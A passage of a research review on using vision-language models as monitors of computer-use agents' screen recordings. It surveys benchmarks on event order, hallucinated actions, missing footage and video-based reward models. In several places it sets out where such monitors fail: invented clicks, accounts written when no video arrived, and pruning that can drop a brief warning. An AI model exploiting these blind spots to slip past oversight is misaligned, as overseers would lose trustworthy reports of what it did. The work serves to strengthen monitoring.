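The remedy that Choi and colleagues propose, TemporalJudge, needs no human labels. It works in four steps:

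1. Software cuts three segments from a video, so their true order is known.
2. The model describes each segment in a short clause, and a filter keeps the sets where each description fits its own segment clearly better than the others.
3. The software joins the descriptions into a true claim and swaps pairs of them to make false ones.
4. Training pushes the score of the true claim above the scores of the false ones for the same video.

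The comparison in the last step cancels the midpoint, so the model can only improve by widening the gap. Another part of the training keeps the model from becoming more likely to accept events that never happened. The whole procedure used 1,933 training examples for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The tests used everyday web videos, videos of people at home, and simulated collisions between objects. Scores are AUC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher score than a random false one. A score of 50 means the judge can't tell them apart, and 100 is perfect. These are the averages over the three sets:

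| Model | Order, before | Order, after | Content, before | Content, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.7 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 71.9 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.0 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.6 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 51.1 | 66.6 | 63.0 | 63.6 |

Models that other researchers had trained as judges did badly on order. LLaVA-Critic-7B scored 57.1, UnifiedReward-7B 57.4 and VideoJudge-7B 50.3. Training a model to judge doesn't seem to teach it order unless the training includes examples with events in the wrong order. In a control that supports this, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with random order labels. It still scored 91.6 on content, but its order score fell to 49.7.

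The averages hide large differences between kinds of footage. The next table breaks down Qwen3-VL-8B's order scores and adds the shuffled and reversed controls.

| | Original frames | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday videos, before training | 56.8 | 52.4 | 49.0 |
| Everyday videos, after | 62.9 | 51.5 | 45.1 |
| Home activities, before | 71.6 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Home activities, after | 81.8 | 53.0 | 39.0 |
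| Simulated collisions, before | 86.7 | 54.9 | 36.4 |
| Simulated collisions, after | 92.4 | 46.5 | 33.8 |

After training, the scores fall to around chance with shuffled frames and below chance with reversed ones, as expected if the judge follows the footage. But a judge that followed it perfectly would score near zero on reversed frames, because the originally true claim would now be the worst of the six possible orderings. Reversing real footage also changes what the actions look like, which makes the comparison less clear for the first two sets. This is less of a problem for collisions, but the trained judge still scored 33.8 on them with reversed frames.

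#### How much the training fixes

Most of the improvement came from making scores comparable across videos. When Choi and colleagues compared only claims about the same video, Qwen3-VL-8B's order score rose by 1.9 points, against 7.3 points overall. Comparable scores are valuable for a monitor because it has to apply one cutoff to every recording. But even after training, the judge ranked the true order first among the six possible ones for only 37% of the everyday videos, up from 27%.

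The model also still misjudged some claims even when it answered the corresponding question correctly. Among claims about three events from the everyday test videos, these cases rose from 59 to 77 out of 305. AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff for accepting a claim, so a judge can rank claims well and still accept too many false ones.

Comparing different orderings gives some of the benefit without training. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B goes from 71.7 to 81.4 if it scores all six orderings of a three-event claim and the best competing score is subtracted from the claim's own. That is higher than the trained version gets when judging claims one at a time, and the trained version reaches 84.9 with the same method. The method takes six judgments per claim and needs the model's raw scores, which a developer using a closed model may not have. In that case, it is reasonable to ask "Did the agent save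 the file before or after attaching it?" instead of asking whether the agent saved first, because the model did better when shown both orders.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first can make it worse at judging the order of events. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a short rationale before its verdict, its order score dropped from 71.7 to 53.1.

Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, also found that judges comparing sequences of cooking pictures were better at detecting wrong content than wrong order. Their best fine-tuned model was right 82% of the time when the wrong sequence contained pictures from another recipe, and 62% when it had two steps swapped. They blame the architecture of current models and say that more data or larger models won't solve the problem. That is hard to accept in full because, with TemporalJudge, fewer than 2,000 suitable examples improved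 order judgments without any change of architecture. Still, Ianaro and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure in brief tests of Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, so newer and larger models don't automatically avoid them.

### Are the tests too hard for people?

A low score means less if people can't do the task either. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, provide an example. They gave models and ten people three tasks with pictures as the queries or answer options:

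| Task | People | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the frames that come before or after an action | 44% | 33.5% (Kimi K2.6) | 25% |
| Pick the frames that show what a stack of blocks does next | 80% | 69.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 25% |
| Say whether a given frame appeared in the video | 80% | 60.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 50% |

In the first task, the closest to a test of order, people were wrong more often than right. The wrong options included the correct frames in reverse, which are hard to distinguish from the right order when the frames differ only slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues use the human scores only to show that the tasks are solvable. They decline to compare people with models, partly because people remember earlier questions and a model starts afresh each time.

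The answer format also affects the score. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose between written descriptions in the first task, it scored 73.9% instead of 30.0%. This format is closer to a monitor's job, since a monitor reads and writes text. But the higher score overstates how well the model can tell the order of events, because two of the three wrong descriptions came from other videos. A model that recognised only the content could rule those out and score 50% by guessing between the remaining two.

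The objection therefore holds for some tests. It also applies to part of *EgoIntent*, where people considered 29% of the next actions impossible to predict reliably. People scored 70.7 there, and the best model scored 53.8 on the same steps. The objection doesn't explain the results on *TimeBlind*, which people solve almost perfectly.

### Which skills are weak

Ordering events is only one of the skills needed to understand time in video, and models are worse at some of these skills than others. Choi and colleagues tested several of them with the same true-or-false format. The table gives average AUC for Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model after training, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a separate version that reasons at length before it answers. The counting scores cover only the simulated collisions.

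| Skill | Untrained | TemporalJudge | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the events happened | 86.9 | 92.4 | 81.6 |
| Which half of the video an event is in | 79.7 | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Order of three events | 71.7 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Whether an event fills most of the video | 66.7 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| How many times something happened | 51.9 | 52.1 | 78.5 |

The models are best at recognising events and placing them roughly in time. Their reports of order are usable when the events are distinct and well separated, as in the collisions, but poor in ordinary footage. Training on order barely improved duration estimates or counting, but the thinking version did much better on both. When two actions happened at the same time, neither the untrained nor the trained model could reliably tell a true "while" from a false "before" or "after".

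The larger models in *TimeBlind* have a different profile. These are the shares of pairs with all four answers right:

| Skill | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order and overlap of events | 69.4% | 49.1% |
| Similar actions, such as opening and closing | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Speed | 57.1% | 21.4% |
| Duration | 46.4% | 42.9% |
| What caused what | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Number of repetitions | 27.8% | 30.6% |
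| Direction of movement | 24.3% | 40.0% |

Some of these categories contain only a few dozen pairs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But both models are weak at counting, and Gemini does best on order. The gaps in direction and force are serious for a robot, because pushing a drawer shut and pulling it open can move it through the same positions.

When the agent works on a computer, software can do much of the work. The action log already records how many times the agent clicked Send and in what sequence, so a model doesn't need to count clicks from pictures. Where the log isn't enough, the monitor could identify the frame in which the figures changed and the frame in which the file was attached, and ordinary code could compare the two frame numbers. That would rely on finding events, which models do better than judging a claim about their order. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Li and colleagues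 tested this on recordings of agents, so a developer would have to check it on footage where the true order is known.

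## Why do models report actions that never happened?

Comparing frame numbers works only if the events the monitor finds are real, and monitors sometimes report actions that the footage doesn't show, called hallucinated actions. In the email task, a monitor might report that the agent pressed Send although the recording ends with an unsent draft.

A true report can also be a lucky guess, as when models correctly answered questions about brief events that none of their frames showed. A monitor that guesses the agent pressed Send may be right about one agent and wrong about another that only drafted the message. A user reading both reports can't tell which one is true.

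### Distortion and fabrication

Researchers have studied such errors for several years, with tests such as VideoHallucer (2024) and VidHalluc (2025). *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, divides the errors into two types. In dynamic distortion, the model reports something that is in the video but gets its order, duration or number of repetitions wrong, or confuses one person or scene with another. In content fabrication, the model reports something the video contains no evidence for.

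Suppose the agent types Dana's address, deletes it and picks the staff list instead. A monitor that reports that the agent replaced the staff list with Dana's address has distorted a real change. If it reports that the agent looked Dana up in the company directory, which the agent never opened, it has fabricated an action. A robot monitor that reports an apple in an empty bowl has also fabricated something.

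The same false sentence can be a distortion or a fabrication, depending on what the video shows. If a model says that a person is standing up, Huang and colleagues call it distortion when the video shows the person sitting down, and fabrication when the person never changes position.

They trace distortion mostly to models' weak grasp of motion and time, and fabrication to expectations from training, or sometimes sounds, that override what the video shows. These causes probably overlap more than the two types of error do. For example, a model may reverse two events because it can't follow their order, or because the reversed order is more familiar.

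### How expectation replaces evidence

A vision-language model learns from text and captioned video in which people who attach a file to an email usually send it. If the frames don't show whether the agent pressed Send, the model can still report that it did, based on what usually happens.

Such guesses are often right. But a monitor that always reports the click, like one that always answers "success", misses every attempt in which the agent failed to send the email. The guesses are least reliable in the unusual cases that a monitor is supposed to catch.

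Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, tested how strongly expectation affects what models report. They first counted how often one action followed another in Charades, a collection of videos of people at home. If N(a, b) is the number of times action b came directly after action a, the probability that b comes next is

P(b | a) = N(a, b) / Σ N(a, b′)

where the sum covers every action b′ that followed a. If agents attached a file 200 times and pressed Send next in 150 of those cases, the probability would be 75%. Chen and colleagues did the same for the action that came before. They took the most frequent transitions for each action, cut the clip so that the expected neighbour was missing, and asked the model whether the video showed it.

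Some models tend to answer yes to any question, so every question came in two versions: whether the video shows the action and whether it shows "no one" doing it. Such a model contradicts itself by answering yes to both, while a model that mistakenly detects the action gives consistent wrong answers, yes to the first and no to the second.

The benchmark has six tests of this kind:

- Object: a common action with a visible object, which the person doesn't perform.
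- Scene: an action that is typical of the place but absent.
- Neighbour: the action that usually comes just before or after, cut from the clip.
- Ending: the outcome of an action such as a dive, a jump or a throw, also cut.
- Meaning: a related action, for example the Heimlich manoeuvre when the video shows CPR.
- Appearance: an action missing from a clip that looks almost the same as one containing it.

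The whole set contains 11,306 clips averaging eight seconds. Chen and colleagues gave 32 frames per clip to ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of these adversarial cases that each model answered correctly in both wordings. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Object | Scene | Neighbour | Ending | Meaning | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsier2-7B | 24.5 | 48.5 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
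| Perception-LM-8B | 36.8 | 63.1 | 34.8 | 22.3 | 38.1 | 34.5 |
| VideoLlama3-7B | 24.7 | 47.1 | 25.0 | 18.1 | 22.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.1 | 53.6 | 25.7 | 11.5 | 39.3 | 36.2 |
| Molmo-2-8B | 28.9 | 49.9 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 26.3 | 14.3 | 11.0 | 20.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18.6 | 32.2 | 15.5 | 7.1 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 19.3 | 37.9 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 21.2 | 24.6 |
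| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 18.4 | 34.3 | 15.1 | 6.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.9 | 50.1 | 19.9 | 5.5 | 25.8 | 27.9 |

Nine of the ten models did worse than guessing when the clip's ending was missing. InternVL3-8B was right 99.8% of the time when the clip included the ending, but only 5.6% of the time when it didn't. Its two answers almost always agreed, so it wasn't simply saying yes. MiniCPM-V-4.5 has a similar score in the table, but it contradicted itself in 91% of cases. A developer who asked only "Did the agent press Send?" would get the same false yes from both models.

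The wording of the request also matters. Eight of the ten models reported the missing ending less often when asked to describe the clip in their own words than when asked a question that named the ending. Tarsier2-7B mentioned it in only 5.7% of its descriptions, while the other nine did so in 36% to 67%. This doesn't prove that the models saw better, because a short description can leave out the ending even if the model didn't notice it was missing. Still, the difference is a reason to have a monitor describe the recording before asking it about a particular action.

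#### How early the model fills in the ending

Chen and colleagues then cut diving videos at different points and asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether the diver entered the water, which happens near the end.

| Share of the dive shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 0.5% |

The diver was still taking off when 30% of the dive had been shown, but most of the model's answers described the diver as already in the water.

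The question was what the video shows, even if it may be reasonable to infer that a diver in the air will hit the water. Such inferences are less reliable for an agent's actions. After a click on Send, for example, the mail program may ask for confirmation or report an error.

The objection also doesn't apply to the home videos. Even in the most strongly linked pairs of actions, the expected action accompanied the other only 26% to 34% of the time. When it was missing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly only 18.4% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the most weakly linked pairs. So the model reported the expected action far more often than that action's frequency would justify.

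Generic actions were a particular problem. Chen and colleagues separated actions that are common with one object from those that are common everywhere, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(action | object) / P(action)]

A high pointwise mutual information (PMI) between an action and an object means that the object makes the action much more likely than usual. All the actions in this comparison were common with their objects. When an action was absent from the video, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly rejected it 67.3% of the time if the PMI was high, but only 21.9% of the time if it was medium and 30.3% if it was low. The low group includes actions such as picking something up or putting it down. If the result carries over to computers, a monitor would be more likely to falsely report a routine click on Save than a distinctive action like changing a password. The study did not test this.

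The absolute scores are weak evidence of how often a current GPT, Claude or Gemini model would invent an agent's action, because the ten models are small, the clips show people rather than agents, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose misleading cases. False reports became more common as the expectation grew stronger, which is better evidence about the mechanism.

### Invented links between events

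An account often explains events as well as listing them, as in "The agent chose the staff list because it couldn't find Dana." Both events may be real but the connection between them invented. In *VERHallu*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such connections with 574 clips of the comedy character Mr. Bean, most of them one to two minutes long. They chose him because he does things in ways that viewers wouldn't expect but can understand from the context. A model that relies on what people normally do will therefore misinterpret his actions.

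There are 7,676 test items in three tasks:

1. In the question task, the model says why something happened, what came next or what happened during a longer event. Four of the seven options are wrong answers that seem likely, two of them from the question alone and two from the question and video together.
2. In the label task, the model decides whether two events have a certain relation and, if so, in which direction. The relations are cause, order, and one event being part of another.
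3. In the swapped-video task, the model gets a question from the first task with a video in which the event doesn't happen. It should answer that it can't tell.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) each answered 200 randomly chosen items per question type.

| | Question: cause | Question: order | Question: part | Label: cause | Label: order | Label: part | Swapped video |
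|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.7 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 24.5 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 28.9 | 28.7 | 34.8 | 31.0 | 34.1 | 33.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.8 | 50.5 | 40.7 | 14.9 | 24.9 | 20.6 | 50.6 |
| Guessing | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 |

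Models score low on labelling causes mostly because they report causal links that don't exist. In 1,238 of the 1,511 pairs, neither event caused the other, so a model that always answered "none" would score 82%. GPT-4o scored 24.5% on a random sample. If that sample had a similar mix, GPT-4o must have reported a cause in at least 70% of the pairs that had none.

On the swapped videos, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT-4o at recognising that the event was absent, although it was the best model at explaining causes and order when the event was in the video. Zhang and colleagues did not test either model's successors.

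### When no footage arrives

A monitor may also receive no footage because the recorder crashed or the upload failed. An error message would be the safe outcome, but *MIRAGE* (2026) gives reason to expect a normal-looking account instead. It reports that models asked about an image they never received often described one that would support their chosen answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from the ones models wrote about real images. Some of the answers were correct, although they rested on invented visual details.

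*Mirage Probes* (2026) flags possible cases of this with the no-video control, applied to single images.

Both works concern still images, but the swapped-video results suggest that video models, too, often answer questions when the footage doesn't contain the answer. In the email task, a monitor could use the instruction alone to write a plausible account in which the agent opens the mail program, attaches the budget and sends it to Dana. A person reading that account couldn't tell that the monitor had seen none of these actions.

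The check therefore has to happen outside the model. Ordinary software can confirm that the expected number of frames arrived, that they aren't all black or identical, and that they belong to the right attempt, and it can discard the verdict if any of these checks fails. A developer could also print a random code on a frame and require the monitor to repeat it. A correct code would prove that the frame arrived and was legible, though not that the monitor used the rest of the recording. Running the no-video control on the monitor's own questions would show what it reports when it receives no video.

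### Accounts of police footage

Footage from body-worn police cameras is a harder and more natural test than short edited clips. The task resembles a monitor's, although the footage shows people rather than AI agents.

*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from public recordings with labels for every second. Models either classify the actions in a clip or answer multiple-choice questions about it. According to Princeton Engineering's news article *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the dataset has 185 hours of footage from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students annotated clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting for example whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

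The article's headline error rate of one in four, from September 2026, is for the best of the 12 models, which got such basic details right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips. The worst was right 11% of the time. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, all from 2025, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble recognising a drawn weapon. Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the errors to training on staged, clear and well-lit video. Screen recordings are sharp and steady, so this explanation applies more to robots than to computer-use agents.

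An error rate of one in four includes both actions the models missed and actions they invented. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, measured the invented ones separately, using 27 British body-camera recordings totaling 118 minutes. Each system listed the events it found, with start and end times. GPT-5 then sorted them into 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use, without adding or removing events. Another model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, checked each event against the recording.

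| System | Reported events without support in the footage |
|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% |

If 14.2% of reported events lack support, an account of ten events contains 1.4 unsupported ones on average. If the errors were independent, about 22% of such accounts (0.858¹⁰) would have no unsupported events. Errors probably cluster in difficult recordings, which would make that share higher, but a reader would still have to check every claim that matters.

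The percentages depend on the judgment of another model, Doubao. Its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 events. It accepted one of the 25 events that people had marked as unsupported, but 25 events are too few to estimate reliably how often it misses an invention. The unsupported category also includes events that were only partly supported or uncertain, which made up ten of the 25, so the share of outright inventions is probably lower than the percentages in the table. The recordings are few and mostly come from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents.

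### Training on videos of what didn't happen

One way to weaken a model's reliance on expectation is to train it on scenes that look alike but contain different actions. Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, generated such videos in four steps:

1. Software picks a representative frame from a real video.
2. A language model, Claude, proposes several other actions that could plausibly start from that frame.
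3. An image editor draws how the scene would look at the end of each action.
4. A video generator fills in the motion between the two frames, which gives clips of about three seconds.

All the clips from one frame share the same people, objects and setting, so the setting can't reveal the action. Poppi and colleagues built 26,167 training pairs from these clips. In 70% of the pairs, the answer stays the same, but only one of the two videos supports it. The rest use a single video with a right answer and a wrong one.

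The training method, a form of direct preference optimization, measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began:

r(answer, video) = log [p_new(answer | video) / p_old(answer | video)]

For the second kind of pair, training increases r(answer, right video) − r(answer, wrong video). A model that ignores the footage treats both videos the same, so the difference stays at zero. The model can increase it only by using what distinguishes the videos.

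Training raised average accuracy on new test clips of the same kind from 57.8% to 66.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.8% to 74.0% for InternVL3-9B. Most of the gain came from the pairs of contrasting answers, which alone raised accuracy to 63.9% and 72.0%. The video pairs added about two points. Qwen improved mostly at ordering events. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which action a clip showed rose only from 78.2% to 80.7%.

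When people reviewed 300 of the generated examples, they judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 5.4% wrong and the rest ambiguous. Poppi and colleagues worked only with generated scenes, but computer-use agents could supply cleaner examples, since a developer can run the same task twice and have the agent press Send in one run and Cancel in the other.

### Subtracting the expectation

Contrastive decoding needs no training. While the model writes its answer, the method compares the word scores it assigns with the real video and with a damaged version. Words that score well even with the damaged video probably owe their score to expectation, so the method lowers them:

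adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with real video − α × score with damaged video

where α sets the strength of the correction. In an invented example, the real recording gives "sent" a score of 2.0 and "cancelled" 1.8, so the model would write "sent". With the damaged recording, "sent" still gets 1.9, but "cancelled" drops to 0.7. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2.1 for "sent" and 2.9 for "cancelled", and the model writes "cancelled".

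*SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses two damaged versions of the video. One adds noise. The other mixes the average of all frames into each frame, which blurs the differences between moments but keeps the objects recognisable. For each word, the method gives more weight to the version that causes the larger shift in the model's attention among the frames.

The next table compares both remedies on two outside tests. EventHallusion tests whether models can tell if certain events occurred, and the VidHalluc column covers the order of events. The two teams started from different baseline scores for the same Qwen model, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

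| Remedy | Model | EventHallusion | VidHalluc, order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterVid | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.4 → 64.4 | 78.5 → 80.0 |
| CounterVid | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.1 → 72.5 | 82.7 → 90.5 |
| CounterVid | InternVL3-9B | 64.6 → 73.7 | 39.3 → 88.8 |
| SEASON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.3 → 66.0 | 59.0 → 77.7 |
| SEASON | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60.2 → 69.2 | 53.0 → 77.5 |
| SEASON | LLaVA-Video-7B | 63.6 → 67.0 | 38.0 → 50.3 |

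Both remedies reduce false reports of events by 2 to 9 points, and most models improve far more on the order of events. However, InternVL3-9B's score at matching captions to videos fell from 76.7% to 69.5% after CounterVid training. With SEASON, two of the three models got slightly worse at VidHalluc's yes-or-no questions about actions, and all three got worse at describing changes of scene. Wu and colleagues also chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may exaggerate the gains. A developer who can get only text answers from a closed model cannot use either remedy, because CounterVid changes the model's weights and SEASON changes its internal processing.

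Contrastive decoding also can't correct the model's expectation when the footage contains no evidence about the click. Damaging the footage then changes nothing, so the two scores are equal. If both are s, the adjusted score is (1 + α)s − αs = s, and the expectation is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit in a similar situation. When they applied an older version of contrastive decoding to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy on swapped videos went from 50.6% to 48.5%. The method can help a monitor that has a picture of the Cancel click but gives it too little weight. If the monitor never received such a picture, it needs to answer that the footage doesn't show what the agent did.

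## How well do models read recordings of agents using computers?

A screen recording should be easier to read than police footage or a home video, partly because text labels most of what is on screen. In an early test, researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University gave vision-language models recordings of people working on a desktop and asked them to list everything each person had done (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2024, *Sharingan*).

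Each entry in the list gave the type of operation (click, select, scroll, drag or type), the element it acted on, and the program. The test had 40 clips of at most ten seconds, most with a single kind of action, and 41 YouTube recordings with an average of 7.7 actions each. GPT-4o did best overall. In the table, recall is the share of real actions that it listed, and precision is the share of listed actions that matched a real one.

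| What had to match | Short clips, recall | Short clips, precision | YouTube, recall | YouTube, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | 83% | 81% | 82% | 70% |
| Type, element and program | 71% | 68% | 53% | 45% |

The headline claim of 70% to 80% accuracy covers only the type of operation. That isn't enough for the email task, where a monitor has to report whether the agent clicked Send or Cancel. When all three parts had to match, more than half of the actions that GPT-4o listed for the YouTube recordings were wrong or didn't match the reference wording closely enough. Some of these mismatches are probably harmless, since many of the elements are hard to describe unambiguously. But the scoring was also lenient because it ignored the order of actions, so an account with every action in the wrong order could have got full marks.

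Consecutive frames of a screen recording are nearly identical, so Chen and colleagues also tried using software to find the changed regions and a model to describe them. This gave worse results, with GPT-4o's recall for the type of operation falling from 82% to 38% on the YouTube recordings. Drawing boxes around the changed regions didn't help either, apparently because the model then neglected the rest of the screen. Many changes also have nothing to do with the user. In one case, a scroll bar appeared and the model reported that somebody had scrolled. In another, the model missed the user dragging a browser tab.

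Screen recordings are hard to read mostly because the important difference between two frames may be only a few characters or the position of the pointer, amid irrelevant pop-ups and animations. Recordings of real tasks are also long, so a monitor may have to find that difference among hundreds of screens.

### Newer attempts to list the actions

Developers have since also used change-detection software to work out when an action happened. *ViBR* (2026), a system that reproduces bugs from app recordings, compares consecutive frames to cut the video into scenes with one action each. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way to turn video tutorials into training data for agents, scores local changes, discounts changes of the whole screen, and takes a settled frame before and after each action. It skips the moment of the click because the pointer is then on the target, which would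 give away the answer to an agent in training. The pointer is good evidence for a monitor, so a developer who uses this method for monitoring should keep that frame.

Some of these systems are designed to guess at what the recording doesn't show, which makes them risky to copy for a monitor. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to watch people work in spreadsheets and suggest better methods. Its prompt tells the model to use what changed to speculate about actions the frames don't show. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) detects actions in screen recordings and has a model write a thought for each one, as if the user were thinking it. A guess may be good enough for a spreadsheet tip, but a monitor should mark which actions it saw and which it inferred.

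*SERUM* (Phu, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) labels screen recordings in several passes, partly to reduce hallucinations and confusion about timing. It evaluates the labels by how well each one predicts the next. This measures how predictable the labels are rather than whether they are true, so a model that always reported the expected next step would do well.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (July 2026) reports the most recent scores. A model has to reconstruct the single action that caused a change on the desktop, and is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

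| Model, at its high reasoning setting | Click | Typing | Drag | Key command | Scroll | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best average, 0.80. The click scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because clicks make up 1,098 of the 1,550 items and a model that always answered "click" would get 0.83 in that column. The scroll scores are imprecise because there are only 33 scrolls. Current models can usually tell that an agent typed something, but they had trouble with the exact content of an action, such as which text the user typed or which keys they pressed. A monitor needs that detail, for example to know which address an agent typed.

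### Verdicts from the video alone

A monitor that only returns a verdict doesn't need a list of the agent's actions. Song, Zhang and colleagues trained such a model, ExeVRM, in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (March 2026). It receives the instruction and the video and answers whether the agent succeeded. It never gets the agent's reasoning or action log, so it can judge any agent in the same way and can't simply copy the agent's closing message.

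The video is a sequence of keyframes, one screenshot taken after each action, played at one per second. An attempt with 40 actions becomes a 40-second video no matter how long the agent took.

#### Failures made from successes

The training set has about 53,000 recordings. Some 23,000 are attempts by 30 different agents at tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and 32% of these succeeded. The other 30,000 come from collections of demonstrations that almost always succeed. A model trained on those alone could learn to accept everything, so Song and colleagues made failures out of them:

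1. They took a stretch of a successful recording.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote a different instruction that would make sense on the same screens but that the recording doesn't fulfil.
3. GPT-5.2 also explained the mismatch and named the step where it becomes evident.
4. People checked the results and kept the good ones.

A recording of somebody emailing the budget to Dana might come with the instruction "Email the budget to Dana and copy Omar." The footage doesn't change with the instruction, so the model can only tell success from failure by comparing the two.

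#### Discarding what doesn't change

Song and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL, which uses 880 tokens for each pair of frames at 720p. A hundred frames therefore take 44,000 tokens, too many to train on with their hardware. Two pruning methods reduce the number of tokens.

Spatial pruning removes large plain areas, such as an empty desktop, from a frame. It compares the features of each patch with those of its four neighbours and links patches that are nearly the same (a distance below 0.3). Linked patches form regions, and any region of more than 40 patches is discarded.

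Temporal pruning looks for repetition across frames:

1. For each position on the screen, the token from the first frame becomes the reference.
2. The method compares the next token at that position with the reference.
3. If their cosine similarity is above 0.9999, it discards the new token.
4. Otherwise it keeps the new token, which becomes the reference from then on.

If the recipient field is empty for ten frames and then shows the staff list for ten more, this method keeps one copy of each state. It compares each token with the last one kept rather than with the previous frame, so a slow change eventually registers. A token reaches the language model only if both methods keep it.

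Qwen3-VL merges frames in pairs, and spatial pruning discards a merged token if *either* frame had a plain area there. Together, these steps could discard the only picture of a warning that opens over an empty background in the second frame of a pair and is gone by the next frame. Song and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

#### What the training improved

The test set has 789 recordings, almost exactly half of them successes, so we can estimate fail recall to within a few points from the published accuracy and success recall.

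| Model | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVRM 8B | 84.7% | 87.7% | 82% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 80.3% | 74.7% | 86% |
| ExeVRM 4B | 80.1% | 82.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | 76.7% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 67.7% | 49.9% | 86% |

ExeVRM 8B performs best because it raises fewer false alarms. It doesn't catch more failures than Seed-2.0-Pro or GPT-5.2, and it probably catches slightly fewer than it did before training. This is a real improvement for a monitor that triggers retries, but the case for using it to supply rewards is much weaker, because missed failures are likely to be the more harmful error there.

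ExeVRM's lead also disappears on the recordings most like those a monitor would watch. On real attempts by agents on Ubuntu, Seed-2.0-Pro scored 85.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.6%, and ExeVRM 8B and GPT-5.2 both 82.5%. Song and colleagues write that ExeVRM leads in every setting, but their results table contradicts this. It leads only on the other three groups of recordings, where the failures come from mismatched instructions like the ones it trained on. The agent attempts cover only ten tasks, so the ranking on them is uncertain. Still, Song and colleagues report a weakness consistent with ExeVRM's lower score. If an agent clicks several wrong cells before finding the right one, ExeVRM may mistake the trial and error for failure.

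#### Video against screenshots

Older judges often see only one or two screenshots. Given the last screenshot and a list of actions, Qwen3-VL 8B correctly judged 55.0% of the Ubuntu recordings made by people. Its accuracy was 58.5% with the first and last screenshots and a more detailed history, and at most 50.0% with all the screenshots at 360p. ExeVRM 8B scored 84.0%. Song and colleagues conclude that dense video is better than sparse screenshots.

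The comparison doesn't support that much. The screenshot methods apparently used the model without training, and the untrained model scored 69.0% from the video, so more than half of the gap comes from training. The scores may also be based on different labels. For the Mac and Windows recordings, the screenshot methods' precision and recall are only possible if about 76% of attempts succeeded, while ExeVRM's imply 50%.

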